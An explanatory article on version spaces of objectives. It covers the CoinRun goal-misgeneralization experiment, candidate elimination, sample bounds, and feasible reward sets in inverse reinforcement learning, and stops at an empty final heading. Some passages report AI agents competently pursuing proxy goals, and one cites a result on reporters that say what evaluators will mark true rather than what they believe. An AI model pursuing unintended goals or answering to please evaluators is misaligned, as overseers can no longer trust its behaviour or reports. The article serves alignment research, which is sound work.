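# Version Spaces of Objectives: Which Goals Fit a Training Distribution and Where They Diverge

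## What is a version space of objectives?

A version space of objectives is the set of all objectives in a class of candidates that fit everything a learning system encountered in training. An objective is whatever a system pursues or is meant to pursue, such as reaching a coin in a game or giving true answers to questions. Training covers only some of the situations a system will later face, so several objectives can fit all of it. Objectives that require identical behaviour during training may require different behaviour afterwards.

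The term comes from older work on learning rules from examples. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method that finds the set of all versions of a rule consistent with positive and negative examples, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have since defined the same kind of set for goals, usually under other names.

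### The CoinRun experiment

The standard illustration is an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts to get more of them. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and no reward for anything else. A program generated the levels with varied layouts, but in every training level the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps.

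Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. The agent still handled the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened across several training runs, though less often when some of the training levels had the coin elsewhere. This is usually called goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues an unintended objective in new situations after receiving correct feedback in training.

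"Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training data because the coin was at the end of all 100,000 levels. A player pursuing either goal could have made the same moves and earned the same points. Only a level with the coin somewhere else could have distinguished the two goals.

The reward specified exactly what the designers wanted, since a coin in a new place still yields 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, uses the coin experiment to distinguish this kind of failure from "goal misspecification", in which the goal that developers supply imperfectly represents the one they intend. Correcting the reward could not have helped the CoinRun agent, because the failure came from which levels the agent saw and what the network learned from them.

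### Basic terms

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In CoinRun, it includes the positions of the agent, the coin, the enemies and the obstacles. An *action* is a move the agent can make in that state, and a *policy* is a rule that selects an action, or assigns a probability to each action, in every state. The trained CoinRun network is a policy because it takes the screen image as input and outputs a probability for each action.

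A *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each transition from one state to the next. The agent's *return* is the discounted sum of these numbers,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999. A coin that the agent reaches after 100 steps then adds about 9.05 to its return, and one that it reaches after 200 steps adds about 8.19, so the best policy takes the quick route. "Best" here always means the highest expected return.

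The *training distribution* is the set of situations that occur in training and how often each occurs. The *intended objective* is the one the designer wants the system to pursue, which in CoinRun is reaching the coin. A *proxy objective* is an unintended one that leads to the same or nearly the same behaviour in training, such as reaching the end of the level. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) instead uses "proxy" for the measure of error and the data on which designers deliberately train a system in place of the true objective.

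### The definition

Any account of which objectives fit has to begin with a list of candidates. This list is the *hypothesis class*, written H: all the objectives that a learner, or a model of the learner, can represent. For training data D, the version space is

V(D) = { R in H : R is consistent with D }.

The definition is incomplete without a test for "consistent". Under one test, R is consistent if it assigns every transition in the data the reward that the agent received there. Under another, R is consistent if the actions in the data are the best available actions under R.

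These tests can produce different sets. A reward function that gives 20 for the coin instead of 10 fails the test of reward values but passes the test of behaviour, because the same moves remain best under it. Another function might give 10 for the coin and 1,000 for entering a reachable corner that the agent never visited. It passes the test of reward values because it matches every reward the agent received, but it fails the test of behaviour because under it the agent should have headed for the corner.

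Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define a "training-compatible goal set" by the trained agent's behaviour. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action the trained agent would take has the highest expected reward under that function. For CoinRun, they write, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

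The version space also contains objectives outside those two families. Langosco and colleagues point out that "navigate towards a tall, left-facing wall" would also explain what their agent did, since such a wall stood beside the coin in every training level. The number of further candidates depends on H. If H contains only "reach the coin", the version space has a single member, but the agent still runs past coins because narrowing H doesn't change its behavior. H can also wrongly omit the intended objective, in which case every objective in V(D) is unintended. *Realizability* is the assumption that H contains the intended objective.

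### A small example

In a toy case, the version space is small enough to write down. Objects have a colour (yellow or grey), a shape (round or square) and a place (right or left), which makes eight kinds of object. An unknown rule determines which kinds earn a reward. In training, the learner sees only two kinds: yellow round objects on the right, which earn the reward, and grey square objects on the left, which do not.

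Suppose H contains the six rules that each reward a single property: being yellow, grey, round, square, on the right, or on the left. The training data rule out "grey", "square" and "left", so the version space consists of "yellow", "round" and "right".

| Object | Reward under "yellow" | Reward under "round" | Reward under "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, round, right (in training) | yes | yes | yes |
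| Yellow, round, left | yes | yes | no |
| Yellow, square, right | yes | no | yes |
| Yellow, square, left | yes | no | no |
| Grey, round, right | no | yes | yes |
| Grey, round, left | no | yes | no |
| Grey, square, right | no | no | yes |
| Grey, square, left (in training) | no | no | no |

The three rules agree only on the two kinds of object in training. The other six kinds make up the *region of disagreement*, the inputs on which at least two members of the version space give different answers. Adding a million more yellow round objects on the right to the training data would not change the table.

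With a larger class, more rules fit the training data. If H contains every possible rule, meaning every way of marking each of the eight kinds as rewarded or not, it has 2⁸ = 256 members. Training settles two of the eight marks, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit, compared with three from the smaller class.

CoinRun has the same structure. If the designer intends "round" and the learner picks up "right", the learner has confused the target's appearance with its usual location. A *distinguishing situation* is one where the best behaviour for the proxy objective is not the best for the intended one. An example here is a choice between a round object on the left and a square object on the right.

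### From the set to the trained system

Three questions are easy to confuse: which objectives fit the training data, where they disagree, and which one the trained system acts on. Once someone has fixed the class of objectives, the data and the test of consistency, logic alone answers the first two, without looking at the trained network. It doesn't determine what the network will do with a square object on the right, because all three surviving rules are equally members of the set.

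*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two settings of the parameters can both perform well on the training data and still differ on new data. Which one training reaches depends on the network's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever leads a learner to one rather than another of the hypotheses that fit the data, and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

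In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based on feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an agent that answers questions honestly, even if the feedback in training is perfect. In their example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers want its honest best guess about whether the sun was shining, but they have no record of sunshine to check the answer against. The reporter might learn to state what it believes, or to give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. Both kinds of reporter earn full marks in training as long as the evaluations are correct. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the dishonest one.

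Asking which objective a network acts on also presupposes that it acts on one. A trained network is a large collection of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, and it doesn't have to contain a reward function. Treating it as though it had one is a modelling assumption. Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal and, for simplicity, that learning a goal amounts to learning a reward function.

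Other authors assume less. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and the network need not represent any of them internally. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a stronger concept, "internally-represented goals". A policy has such goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They consider it an open question how far existing "model-free" policies, which learn to act without a separate model of how the world responds, plan in this way.

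The CoinRun agent is model-free and was trained with proximal policy optimization, one of the methods Alexander Turner addresses in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward is a signal that reshapes the network during training, and that we should not expect the finished agent to value reward for its own sake. If he is right, the designers' reward function is one member of the version space among others, with no special status as a description of what the agent pursues.

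Langosco and colleagues found direct evidence that a single reward function can be too simple a description of an agent. Their agent has an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates the return still to come and so guides the actor's training. They built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor's moves therefore fit one proxy, "go right", and the critic's estimates fit another, "get to the wall".

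Brown and Young (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, where they tested for coherent preferences instead of assuming them. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, some on one goal and others on two in succession. They then gave each agent a choice between every pair from a set of 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair. Training had never required a choice between two objects, so it did not determine which ones the agents should prefer.

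If an agent acts as though each object had a value, one score per object should account for all its choices. Brown and Young modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. A single scale of value therefore approximates these agents' behaviour well, even far outside training. These results come from mazes of eight by eight squares, and scores that predict an agent's choices need not correspond to anything stored in its network.

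## How does classical concept learning keep track of every hypothesis that fits?

In concept learning, a learner sees objects labelled by whether they belong to a category and has to work out a rule for membership. Many learning programs return one rule that fits the examples, but Mitchell's method, candidate elimination, keeps every rule that fits.

Listing the surviving rules one by one works for a class of six, but a realistic class can have billions. Mitchell's solution in *Generalization as Search* (1982) was to store only the edges of the set. Haussler's *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (1989) describes these edges as two subsets of the version space: S, its most specific hypotheses, and G, its most general ones.

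### Ordering rules by generality

A rule *covers* an object if it marks the object as rewarded. One rule is more general than another if it covers everything the other covers and something else. "Yellow" is more general than "yellow and round" because it also covers yellow squares. Neither "yellow" nor "round" is more general than the other, since only "yellow" covers a yellow square and only "round" covers a grey round object.

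A rule in the version space belongs to S if no other rule there is more specific, and to G if no other rule there is more general. Together, S and G represent the whole version space, because a rule fits the data if and only if it belongs to S or G or lies between a member of S and a member of G.

Any rule h that lies between some s in S and some g in G fits the examples. It covers every positive example because it covers everything s covers, and s covers every positive example. It covers no negative example because it covers nothing outside g, and g covers no negative example. Conversely, every rule that fits lies between a member of S and a member of G. From any rule that fits, we can keep moving to a more specific rule that also fits until there are none left. In a finite class this has to stop, and it stops at a member of S. Moving to more general rules in the same way ends at a member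 of G.

The boundaries also show where the remaining rules agree. If every member of S covers a new object, so does every rule in the version space, and if no member of G covers it, no rule does. Otherwise, at least two rules disagree about the object, so the learner can find the region of disagreement without listing the rules between S and G.

### Candidate elimination on the coloured objects

Suppose the class for the coloured objects in the earlier example now contains *conjunctions*, which are rules that join properties with "and". For each of the three attributes (colour, shape and place), a conjunction can require either value or leave the attribute out, which gives 3³ = 27 rules, from "anything" to "grey and square and left". Adding the rule "nothing", which covers no object, brings the total to 28.

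The learner starts with "nothing" in S and "anything" in G. A positive example then has two effects:

1. The learner removes from G every rule that fails to cover the example.
2. It replaces each rule in S that fails to cover the example with the smallest generalisations that do, and keeps those that still lie below some member of G.

When an example is negative, the learner removes from S every rule that covers it. It replaces each rule in G that covers the example with the smallest specialisations that don't, keeping only those at least as general as some member of S. After either kind of example, the learner also deletes any rule in S that is more general than another rule in S, and any rule in G that is more specific than another rule in G.

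| Example | S | G | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | nothing | anything | 28 |
| Yellow, round, right: positive | yellow and round and right | anything | 8 |
| Grey, square, left: negative | yellow and round and right | yellow; round; right | 7 |
| Yellow, round, left: positive | yellow and round | yellow; round | 3 |

The first example moves S up from "nothing" to a full description of the one object seen so far. Eight rules cover that object, since a rule can include or omit each of its three properties.

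The second example rules out "anything". Six one-property rules could replace it, but "grey", "square" and "left" cover the negative object, so only "yellow", "round" and "right" go into G. The version space now has seven members: these three rules, the three pairs they form, and the conjunction of all three.

The third example corresponds to a CoinRun level with the coin away from the wall. Because its object is on the left, it eliminates "right" from G and removes that condition from the description in S. The hypotheses "yellow", "round" and "yellow and round" remain, and none of them depends on location.

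Of these three rules, only "yellow" covers a yellow square. If the teacher labels a yellow square positive, S generalizes to "yellow", G loses "round", and only "yellow" remains. If the label is negative, "round" and "yellow and round" both remain, and the learner needs a grey round object to decide between them. Once S and G contain the same single rule, the learner has identified the target, provided that the class contains it and the labels are correct.

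### How many examples are enough?

Training often ends before S and G meet, and a learner that has to act must then pick one of the remaining rules. How wrong can it be? The standard answer assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a probability distribution P. The *error* of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the true rule on another object drawn from P. The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* call a version space ε-exhausted when every rule in it has error below ε, and they cite a theorem of Haussler's from 1988 on how many examples this takes. If the class H is finite and contains the true rule, then

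m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough for every consistent rule to have error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |H| is the number of rules in the class, and δ is the accepted risk of an unrepresentative sample. For the 28 conjunctions with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 10 × (3.33 + 3.00) = 63.3, so 64 examples suffice.

For the proof, a rule is bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule agrees with the label of one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with the labels of m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

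The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, so even a large class can need few examples. With 20 two-valued attributes there are about 3.5 billion conjunctions, and 250 examples are enough for the same ε and δ. If the class is unrestricted and contains every possible rule on those 20 attributes, the formula gives about 7.3 million examples, several times the number of distinct objects.

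For infinite classes, *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) replaces the count of rules with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of objects that the class can divide into positives and negatives in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "size between a and b" have dimension 2. They can label two objects of different sizes in all four ways, but no such rule can cover the smallest and largest of three objects without also covering the middle one. A class with a lower dimension has a stronger bias and takes fewer examples to learn.

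These guarantees cover every consistent rule in the class, so they hold however the learner chooses among those rules. Haussler's 1986 paper gives two algorithms for learning conjunctions. One returns the most specific conjunction that fits, and the other builds a short one by repeatedly adding the property that excludes the most negative examples. After the three coloured objects above, the first algorithm returns "yellow and round", while the second returns "yellow" or "round", depending on how it breaks a tie. The theorem's guarantee is the same for all three answers, although "yellow" also accepts yellow squares and "round" also accepts grey round objects.

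### The assumption of one distribution

The distribution P generates the training examples, so a bad rule probably contradicts at least one of them. P also defines the error that the conclusion bounds. Haussler describes the 1986 results as "distribution-free", meaning that they hold for any P, but the same P must generate the examples and define the error.

Suppose the true rule is "round" and P produces only yellow round objects on the right and grey square objects on the left. All seven conjunctions in the table's third row then survive any number of examples. The theorem holds for them, since each has zero error under P. But if the learner then applies the rule "right" to square objects on the right and round objects on the left, it is wrong every time. The proof does not cover these objects because P gives them probability zero, so a rule's mistakes on them could never have shown up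 in training.

The error can grow less when the distribution changes less. If no object is more than k times as probable under the new distribution as under P, a rule with error ε under P has error at most kε under the new one. But this bound requires an extra assumption about the new situations, and no finite k exists when some of them never occur in training.

### Wrong labels

Candidate elimination never brings back a rule it has removed, so one wrong label can permanently eliminate the true rule. Suppose the true rule is again "round", and the teacher mistakenly labels the third object, the yellow round one on the left, as negative. Four rules survive, but "round" is not among them, because they all require the object to be on the right. The learner gets no sign of the error until it meets a positive example on the left, which empties the version space.

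A version space can become empty because a label is wrong (noise) or because the true rule is outside the hypothesis class (a failure of realizability), and the data alone do not show which. The lecture slides *Classification (Categorization)* contain an example. A small red circle and a large red circle are positive, while a red triangle and a blue circle are negative, so the rule "red and circle" fits. Then a medium-sized red circle is labeled negative. No conjunction fits any more, because one that covers both the small and the large red circle cannot mention size and so covers the medium one as well. The label may be wrong, or the true rule may be something like "red circles that are not medium-sized", which is not a conjunction.

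In *Incremental Version-Space Merging* (Hirsh, 1990), Haym Hirsh proposed a repair that lets a version space be any set of concepts that two boundaries can represent, even if the concepts are not all strictly consistent with the data. Each piece of information produces a set, which the learner intersects with the one it already has. With ordinary examples, this gives the same result as before. The positive yellow round object on the right leaves eight conjunctions. The negative grey square on the left leaves all the conjunctions that do not cover it. The two sets have seven members in common.

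When an example is doubtful, the learner can keep a larger set of hypotheses. *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* (Hirsh, 1990) considers data in which a small change to the description of any bad example would turn it into a good one. The learner then also keeps concepts that miss an example by only a small amount. If the third coloured object's place might be a recording error, the learner should accept any conjunction that covers a yellow round object on either side. All seven earlier rules pass, so a recording error can no longer eliminate the true rule, but the learner also learns nothing about place from the example. The method does not help when the description is accurate and the label is wrong, unless the object lies close to the edge of the concept.

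Another option is to accept hypotheses that conflict with a few examples. Haussler's 1989 paper shows that, with a reasonably large sample, any hypothesis consistent with all but a small fraction of the examples is probably good, which again means that it has low error on the distribution that produced the sample.

### When the boundaries become too large

The boundaries save memory only if they are small. Haussler showed in 1988 that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even for conjunctions of simple attributes. Consider objects with 40 yes-or-no properties. The first example is positive and has all 40. The next 20 are negative. Each lacks two properties, and no two of them lack the same property. To exclude a negative example, a conjunction must require at least one of the two properties it lacks. The most general conjunctions require exactly one from each pair, and there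 are 2²⁰ ways to choose, so 21 examples produce a G with 1,048,576 members.

S contains only one rule here, which requires all 40 properties. Haussler noted in 1989 that S never has more than one member for conjunctions of this kind. A learner that needs only one consistent rule can compute S from the positive examples and then check it against the negative ones.

This shortcut fails for scenes with several objects. Suppose the rules have the form "the scene contains an object with these properties and another with those". One positive scene contains a yellow round object and a grey square one, and a second contains a yellow square object and a grey round one. If the learner pairs the objects by colour, the most specific rule that fits both scenes is "a yellow object and a grey object". If it pairs them by shape, the rule is "a round object and a square object". Neither rule is more general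 than the other, so both belong in S, and further scenes can increase the number of possibilities.

Haussler proves that S and G can both grow exponentially even when every scene has exactly two objects, every attribute is yes-or-no, and the rules mention no relations between the objects. Under these restrictions, deciding whether any rule fits the examples is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The search for a consistent rule can be intractable even when the number of examples needed is moderate.

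Several methods avoid storing one or both boundaries in full. *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) keeps S but replaces G with a list of the negative examples. A rule then belongs to the version space if it is at least as general as some member of S and covers nothing on the list. For the objects with 40 properties, the learner stores one conjunction and 20 objects instead of a million rules. *Iterative versionspaces* (Sablon, De Raedt and Bruynooghe, 1994) stores one member of S and one of G at a time, with enough information to backtrack to the others, so memory grows only in proportion to the data.

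*Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) drops both boundaries and works directly on the training data. The method needs only a procedure for the consistency problem, which is to decide whether any rule in the class fits a given set of labelled examples. To check whether the version space agrees on a new object, a learner can run this procedure twice, adding the object first as a positive example and then as a negative one. If the answer is yes both times, at least two of the remaining rules disagree about the object. When a yellow square is added to the three coloured objects, "yellow" fits if the square is labelled positive, and "round" fits if it is labelled negative.

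*Version spaces and the consistency problem* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 2004) proves that reasoning with version spaces is tractable if and only if the consistency problem is. The result covers classes such as halfspaces, rules that divide a space of numerical attributes with a flat boundary.

### From concepts to objectives

The definition of a version space applies to objectives without change, and so does the method of checking a new case twice. A designer can test whether training has settled what a system should do in some situation by checking whether any objective in the class fits the data and recommends one action there, and whether another fits the data and recommends a different one. These checks may be hard, but they don't require boundaries or an ordering.

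The sample bound also applies to objectives, but again only for examples drawn from the training distribution. In CoinRun, the examples can be whole levels but not successive screens within a level, which are not independent draws because they depend on the agent's earlier moves. An objective is consistent if it recommends the same behaviour as the intended one in every training level. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the 100,000 training levels are enough for a class of about 10⁴² objectives. Any consistent objective in such a class would probably differ from the intended one in at most one level in a thousand from the same generator. "Reach the end of the level" easily meets this condition, but the bound does not cover levels with the coin elsewhere.

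The labels are harder to replace. In concept learning, the teacher states whether the true rule covers each object. The closest counterpart for objectives is a reward for a particular transition, but often the only evidence is behaviour. If a person picks a yellow round object on the left over a grey square one on the right, the choice is evidence against "right" but does not establish that the chosen object earns a reward. Two labelled examples were enough to eliminate "anything" and "nothing", but this choice is consistent with both, because under either rule the two objects are equally good.

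The reasoning behind S and G also fails when the evidence comes from behaviour. One natural ordering places a reward function above another if it gives at least as much reward everywhere. Suppose a person chooses A over B. A function that gives 1 to A and 0 to B fits this choice, and so does one that gives 3 to A and 2 to B. A third function, which gives 1 to A and 2 to B, lies between them in the ordering, but under it the person should have chosen B. Two consistent reward functions can therefore have an inconsistent one between them, so boundaries in this ordering no longer describe the set of consistent functions.

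Candidate elimination stores a representation of the entire version space, so a learner that uses it can detect that a yellow square is ambiguous. Training the CoinRun agent, a neural network, produced one setting of its parameters and no record of the other objectives that would have fitted the same 100,000 levels.

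## What must two objectives share to be indistinguishable in training?

Whether an objective fits the training data depends on which test of consistency the designer uses, as the CoinRun example of the unvisited corner showed. Besides equal reward values and the same best actions, the designer can require two objectives to have the same set of best policies or nearly equal return.

### One choice under four tests

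Suppose an agent in a training state can go to A or to B. It receives a reward on arrival, and the episode ends. During training it tried both, received 0 at A and 1 at B, and learned to go to B every time. Another state, C, never occurred during training, and no action leads to it from the training state. An objective is then a list of three numbers, r(A), r(B) and r(C), or a point in three-dimensional space.

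| Test of consistency | Condition | Version space |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reward values in the visited states | r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1 | a line |
| The agent's action is a best action | r(B) ≥ r(A) | a half-space with its boundary |
| Same set of best policies in training as the intended objective | r(B) > r(A) | a half-space without its boundary |
| The agent's action earns within ε of the best | r(B) ≥ r(A) − ε | a slightly larger half-space |

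None of the conditions mentions r(C), so a reward of 1,000 at C passes all four tests, and so does a reward of −1,000.

On the boundary r(A) = r(B), going to A and going to B are both best actions. An agent with such an objective might go to A half the time and lose reward, and training would correct it. If two objectives have the same set of best policies in training, an agent that maximises either one earns the full training reward however it breaks ties. Friedl and colleagues use this stricter test in their impossibility proof.

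The test with a tolerance is useful because trained agents make mistakes. An agent that goes to A once in a hundred episodes is not optimal under the intended objective, but its average *regret*, the return it loses compared with the best policy, is only 0.01. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore keeps the intended objective in the version space.

The tolerance means little without a fixed reward scale. With r(A) = 0.01 and r(B) = 0, the best action is A, but an agent that always goes to B loses only 0.01, so the objective passes. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 changes no preference but raises the loss to 10, so the objective fails. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe the same problem when reward functions are compared number by number. If every reward is tiny, reversing all the signs hardly changes the numbers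 but reverses the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that ignores scale and equals zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

Tolerating an inexact fit can also lead to worse behaviour later. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) uses cost functions, where lower is better, and allows each one to miss the conditions for an exact fit by up to ε. For every cost function within this tolerance, the paper bounds how much worse that function's best policy can be than the demonstrated policy, as judged by the most favourable of the exactly fitting cost functions. The bound is ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), or 101ε when γ = 0.99. It is not guaranteed to hold under the intended cost function, which may not be the most favourable one.

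Two policies can earn the same reward in training but very different rewards elsewhere. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) proves this for models that learn from automatically checked answers by constructing two policies that respond identically to every training prompt and earn full reward. When a test prompt asks for an answer format absent from training, one policy uses the requested format and the other uses a familiar one. Their average test rewards differ by at least the share of such prompts times the reward lost for the wrong format. If 20% of test prompts ask for the new format and an answer in the wrong format loses half a point, the difference is at least 0.1. The result concerns what the training reward determines and does not predict which policy a particular algorithm would learn.

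### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar define their goal set using the test of best actions. A reward vector θ lists one reward per state, and θ* is the reward vector used in training. S_train contains the states visited in training, and S_ood contains all the others. The goal set G_T contains every θ for which, in each state s in S_train, the action that the trained agent f(θ*) would take has the highest expected reward according to θ.

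The definition refers to what the trained agent does, which may not be optimal under θ*. If the agent acts suboptimally in one training state, G_T can exclude θ* itself. Krakovna and Kramar avoid this by assuming that f returns a policy that is optimal on the training data.

They also claim that swapping rewards among the states in S_ood never takes a vector out of G_T, and their theorem about shutdown relies on this claim. They argue that rewards in unseen states do not change what the agent received in training. That is enough for the test of reward values, but under the test in their definition, the claim also needs the condition that no action available in a training state leads to an unseen state. Suppose the training state also had a door to C, which the agent never used. Then a vector in G_T must also satisfy r(B) ≥ r(C). If r(C) is 0 and another unseen state has a reward of 10, swapping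 the two makes the door the best choice, so the new vector is not in G_T. The claim does hold for CoinRun levels with the coin in a new place, because no move in a training level leads to one of them.

### Ng and Russell's condition

In a longer task, the best action depends on everything that follows it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives the exact set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

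Let R be the list of rewards for n states, and relabel the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ in every state. For each action a, the matrix P_a contains the probabilities of moving from each state (its row) to each state (its column). Write P₁ for the matrix of a₁. The value V of a state is the expected return from there under the policy, so

V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is below 1.

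A policy is optimal if and only if no one-step change improves it in any state. If the agent takes a instead of a₁ once and then returns to the policy, its expected return is R + γP_aV instead of R + γP₁V. Both contain R, so the policy is optimal exactly when P₁V ≥ P_aV in every state, for every other action a. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

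Each row of this inequality concerns one state and one alternative action. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) write each row as F·R ≥ 0, where F is a list of n numbers that depends only on the environment and the policy. This means R must lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. With k actions, there are n(k − 1) rows.

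The choice between A and B fits this form if the agent stays forever in whichever state it enters. With γ = 0.9 and the states in the order start, A, B, C, the row for going to A is (0, −10, 10, 0). The condition is then 10r(B) − 10r(A) ≥ 0, which defines the same half-space as before.

The solutions form a *convex cone*, meaning that multiplying a solution by a positive number, or adding two solutions, gives another solution. This is because every row is linear and has zero on its right-hand side. The average of two fitting reward functions therefore also fits, though a function that lies between them state by state may not. Linearity also lets linear programming efficiently find the solution that scores best on a chosen criterion, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

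Constant reward functions always belong to the cone. If every state has reward c, every state has value c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does, so both sides of every comparison are equal. Sometimes constant functions are the only members. Suppose there are two states, the actions are "stay" and "switch", and the policy always stays. Staying in the first state requires r(1) ≥ r(2), and staying in the second requires r(2) ≥ r(1), so the two rewards must be equal. Komanduru and Honorio also list a case in which no non-zero reward function makes the policy optimal, but this case cannot arise when rewards depend only on states, because any non-zero constant reward makes every policy optimal.

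The constant has to cover every state, including those after an episode ends. An objective that gives 1 per step until a CoinRun level ends and 0 afterwards is therefore not constant. Its best policy is to stay alive and avoid the coin.

Excluding constant reward functions requires an assumption beyond the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. A related method, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes and extends, requires every action the demonstrator never took to be worse than the best action by at least a margin δ. This excludes constant reward functions, but also any objective under which an untried action would have been just as good.

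### Keeping only the training states

Ng and Russell's condition includes rows for every state, but training rarely covers every state. If we keep only the rows for training states, the cone stays the same or grows, because there are fewer conditions to meet. But rewards in unseen states can still appear in the remaining rows, since V adds up all the rewards that follow an action.

To compute V, we also have to assume what the agent would do in unseen states, where nobody has observed it. Suppose a door in the training state leads to an unseen room with a button worth 10 and an exit worth 0, and we assume the agent would take the exit. The row for using the door then compares going to B, worth 1, with entering the room, worth 0, so the reward function passes. Yet under that function the agent should have gone through the door and pressed the button. Checking one-step changes proves that a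 policy is optimal only if we do it in every state.

*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) compares two definitions of the *feasible reward set*, the usual name for a version space of reward functions in this literature. The older definition requires the demonstrator's action to be best in every state. The newer one includes every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy as a whole maximises return. Both exclude the reward function that makes the button worth 10. If the button is worth 0.5 instead, the older definition still excludes the function, because taking the exit would be a mistake once inside the room. The newer definition includes it, because going to B is still better than entering the room.

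Rewards outside the visited states are therefore almost unconstrained. However, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the rewards on transitions out of the visited states may have to offset the rewards available beyond them. With γ = 0.9, the button worth 10 adds 9 to the return of an agent that uses the door. B is still the agent's only optimal choice if the reward for going through the door is below −8.

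Often the learner does not know where an untried action leads. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no test with a score that is zero when a reward function fits, and calculates the best and worst scores that partial data allow. Few functions score zero even in the worst case. If the data come only from an optimal expert who always takes the same action in a given situation, a function can do so only if it gives that action the highest immediate reward in every situation the expert visited. An untried action might lead to the same place as the expert's action, and then only the immediate reward separates them. A learner that accepted only these functions would exclude every objective that involves giving up reward now for more later.

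### Differences that never affect behaviour

Some ambiguity is harmless because the objectives have the same best policies everywhere, including in situations that training never covered. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is an obvious case. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious one, *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number and gives terminal states zero. Then add

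γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent goes from a start with potential 2 through a state with potential 5 to the end of the episode, where the potential is 0. The first move adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The second adds 0 − 5 = −5, which discounting reduces to −4.5. The total change is −2, the negative of the starting potential. On every path, each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting potential affects the total. All paths from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

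The cancellation does not depend on how likely each path is, so shaping preserves the best policies under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. A designer could add a potential that rises near the coin in CoinRun without changing which policies are best. A plain bonus for each step to the right, with no charge for steps to the left, could make walking back and forth worthwhile. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or a positive linear transformation may lead to suboptimal policies.

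### Differences that matter when the environment changes

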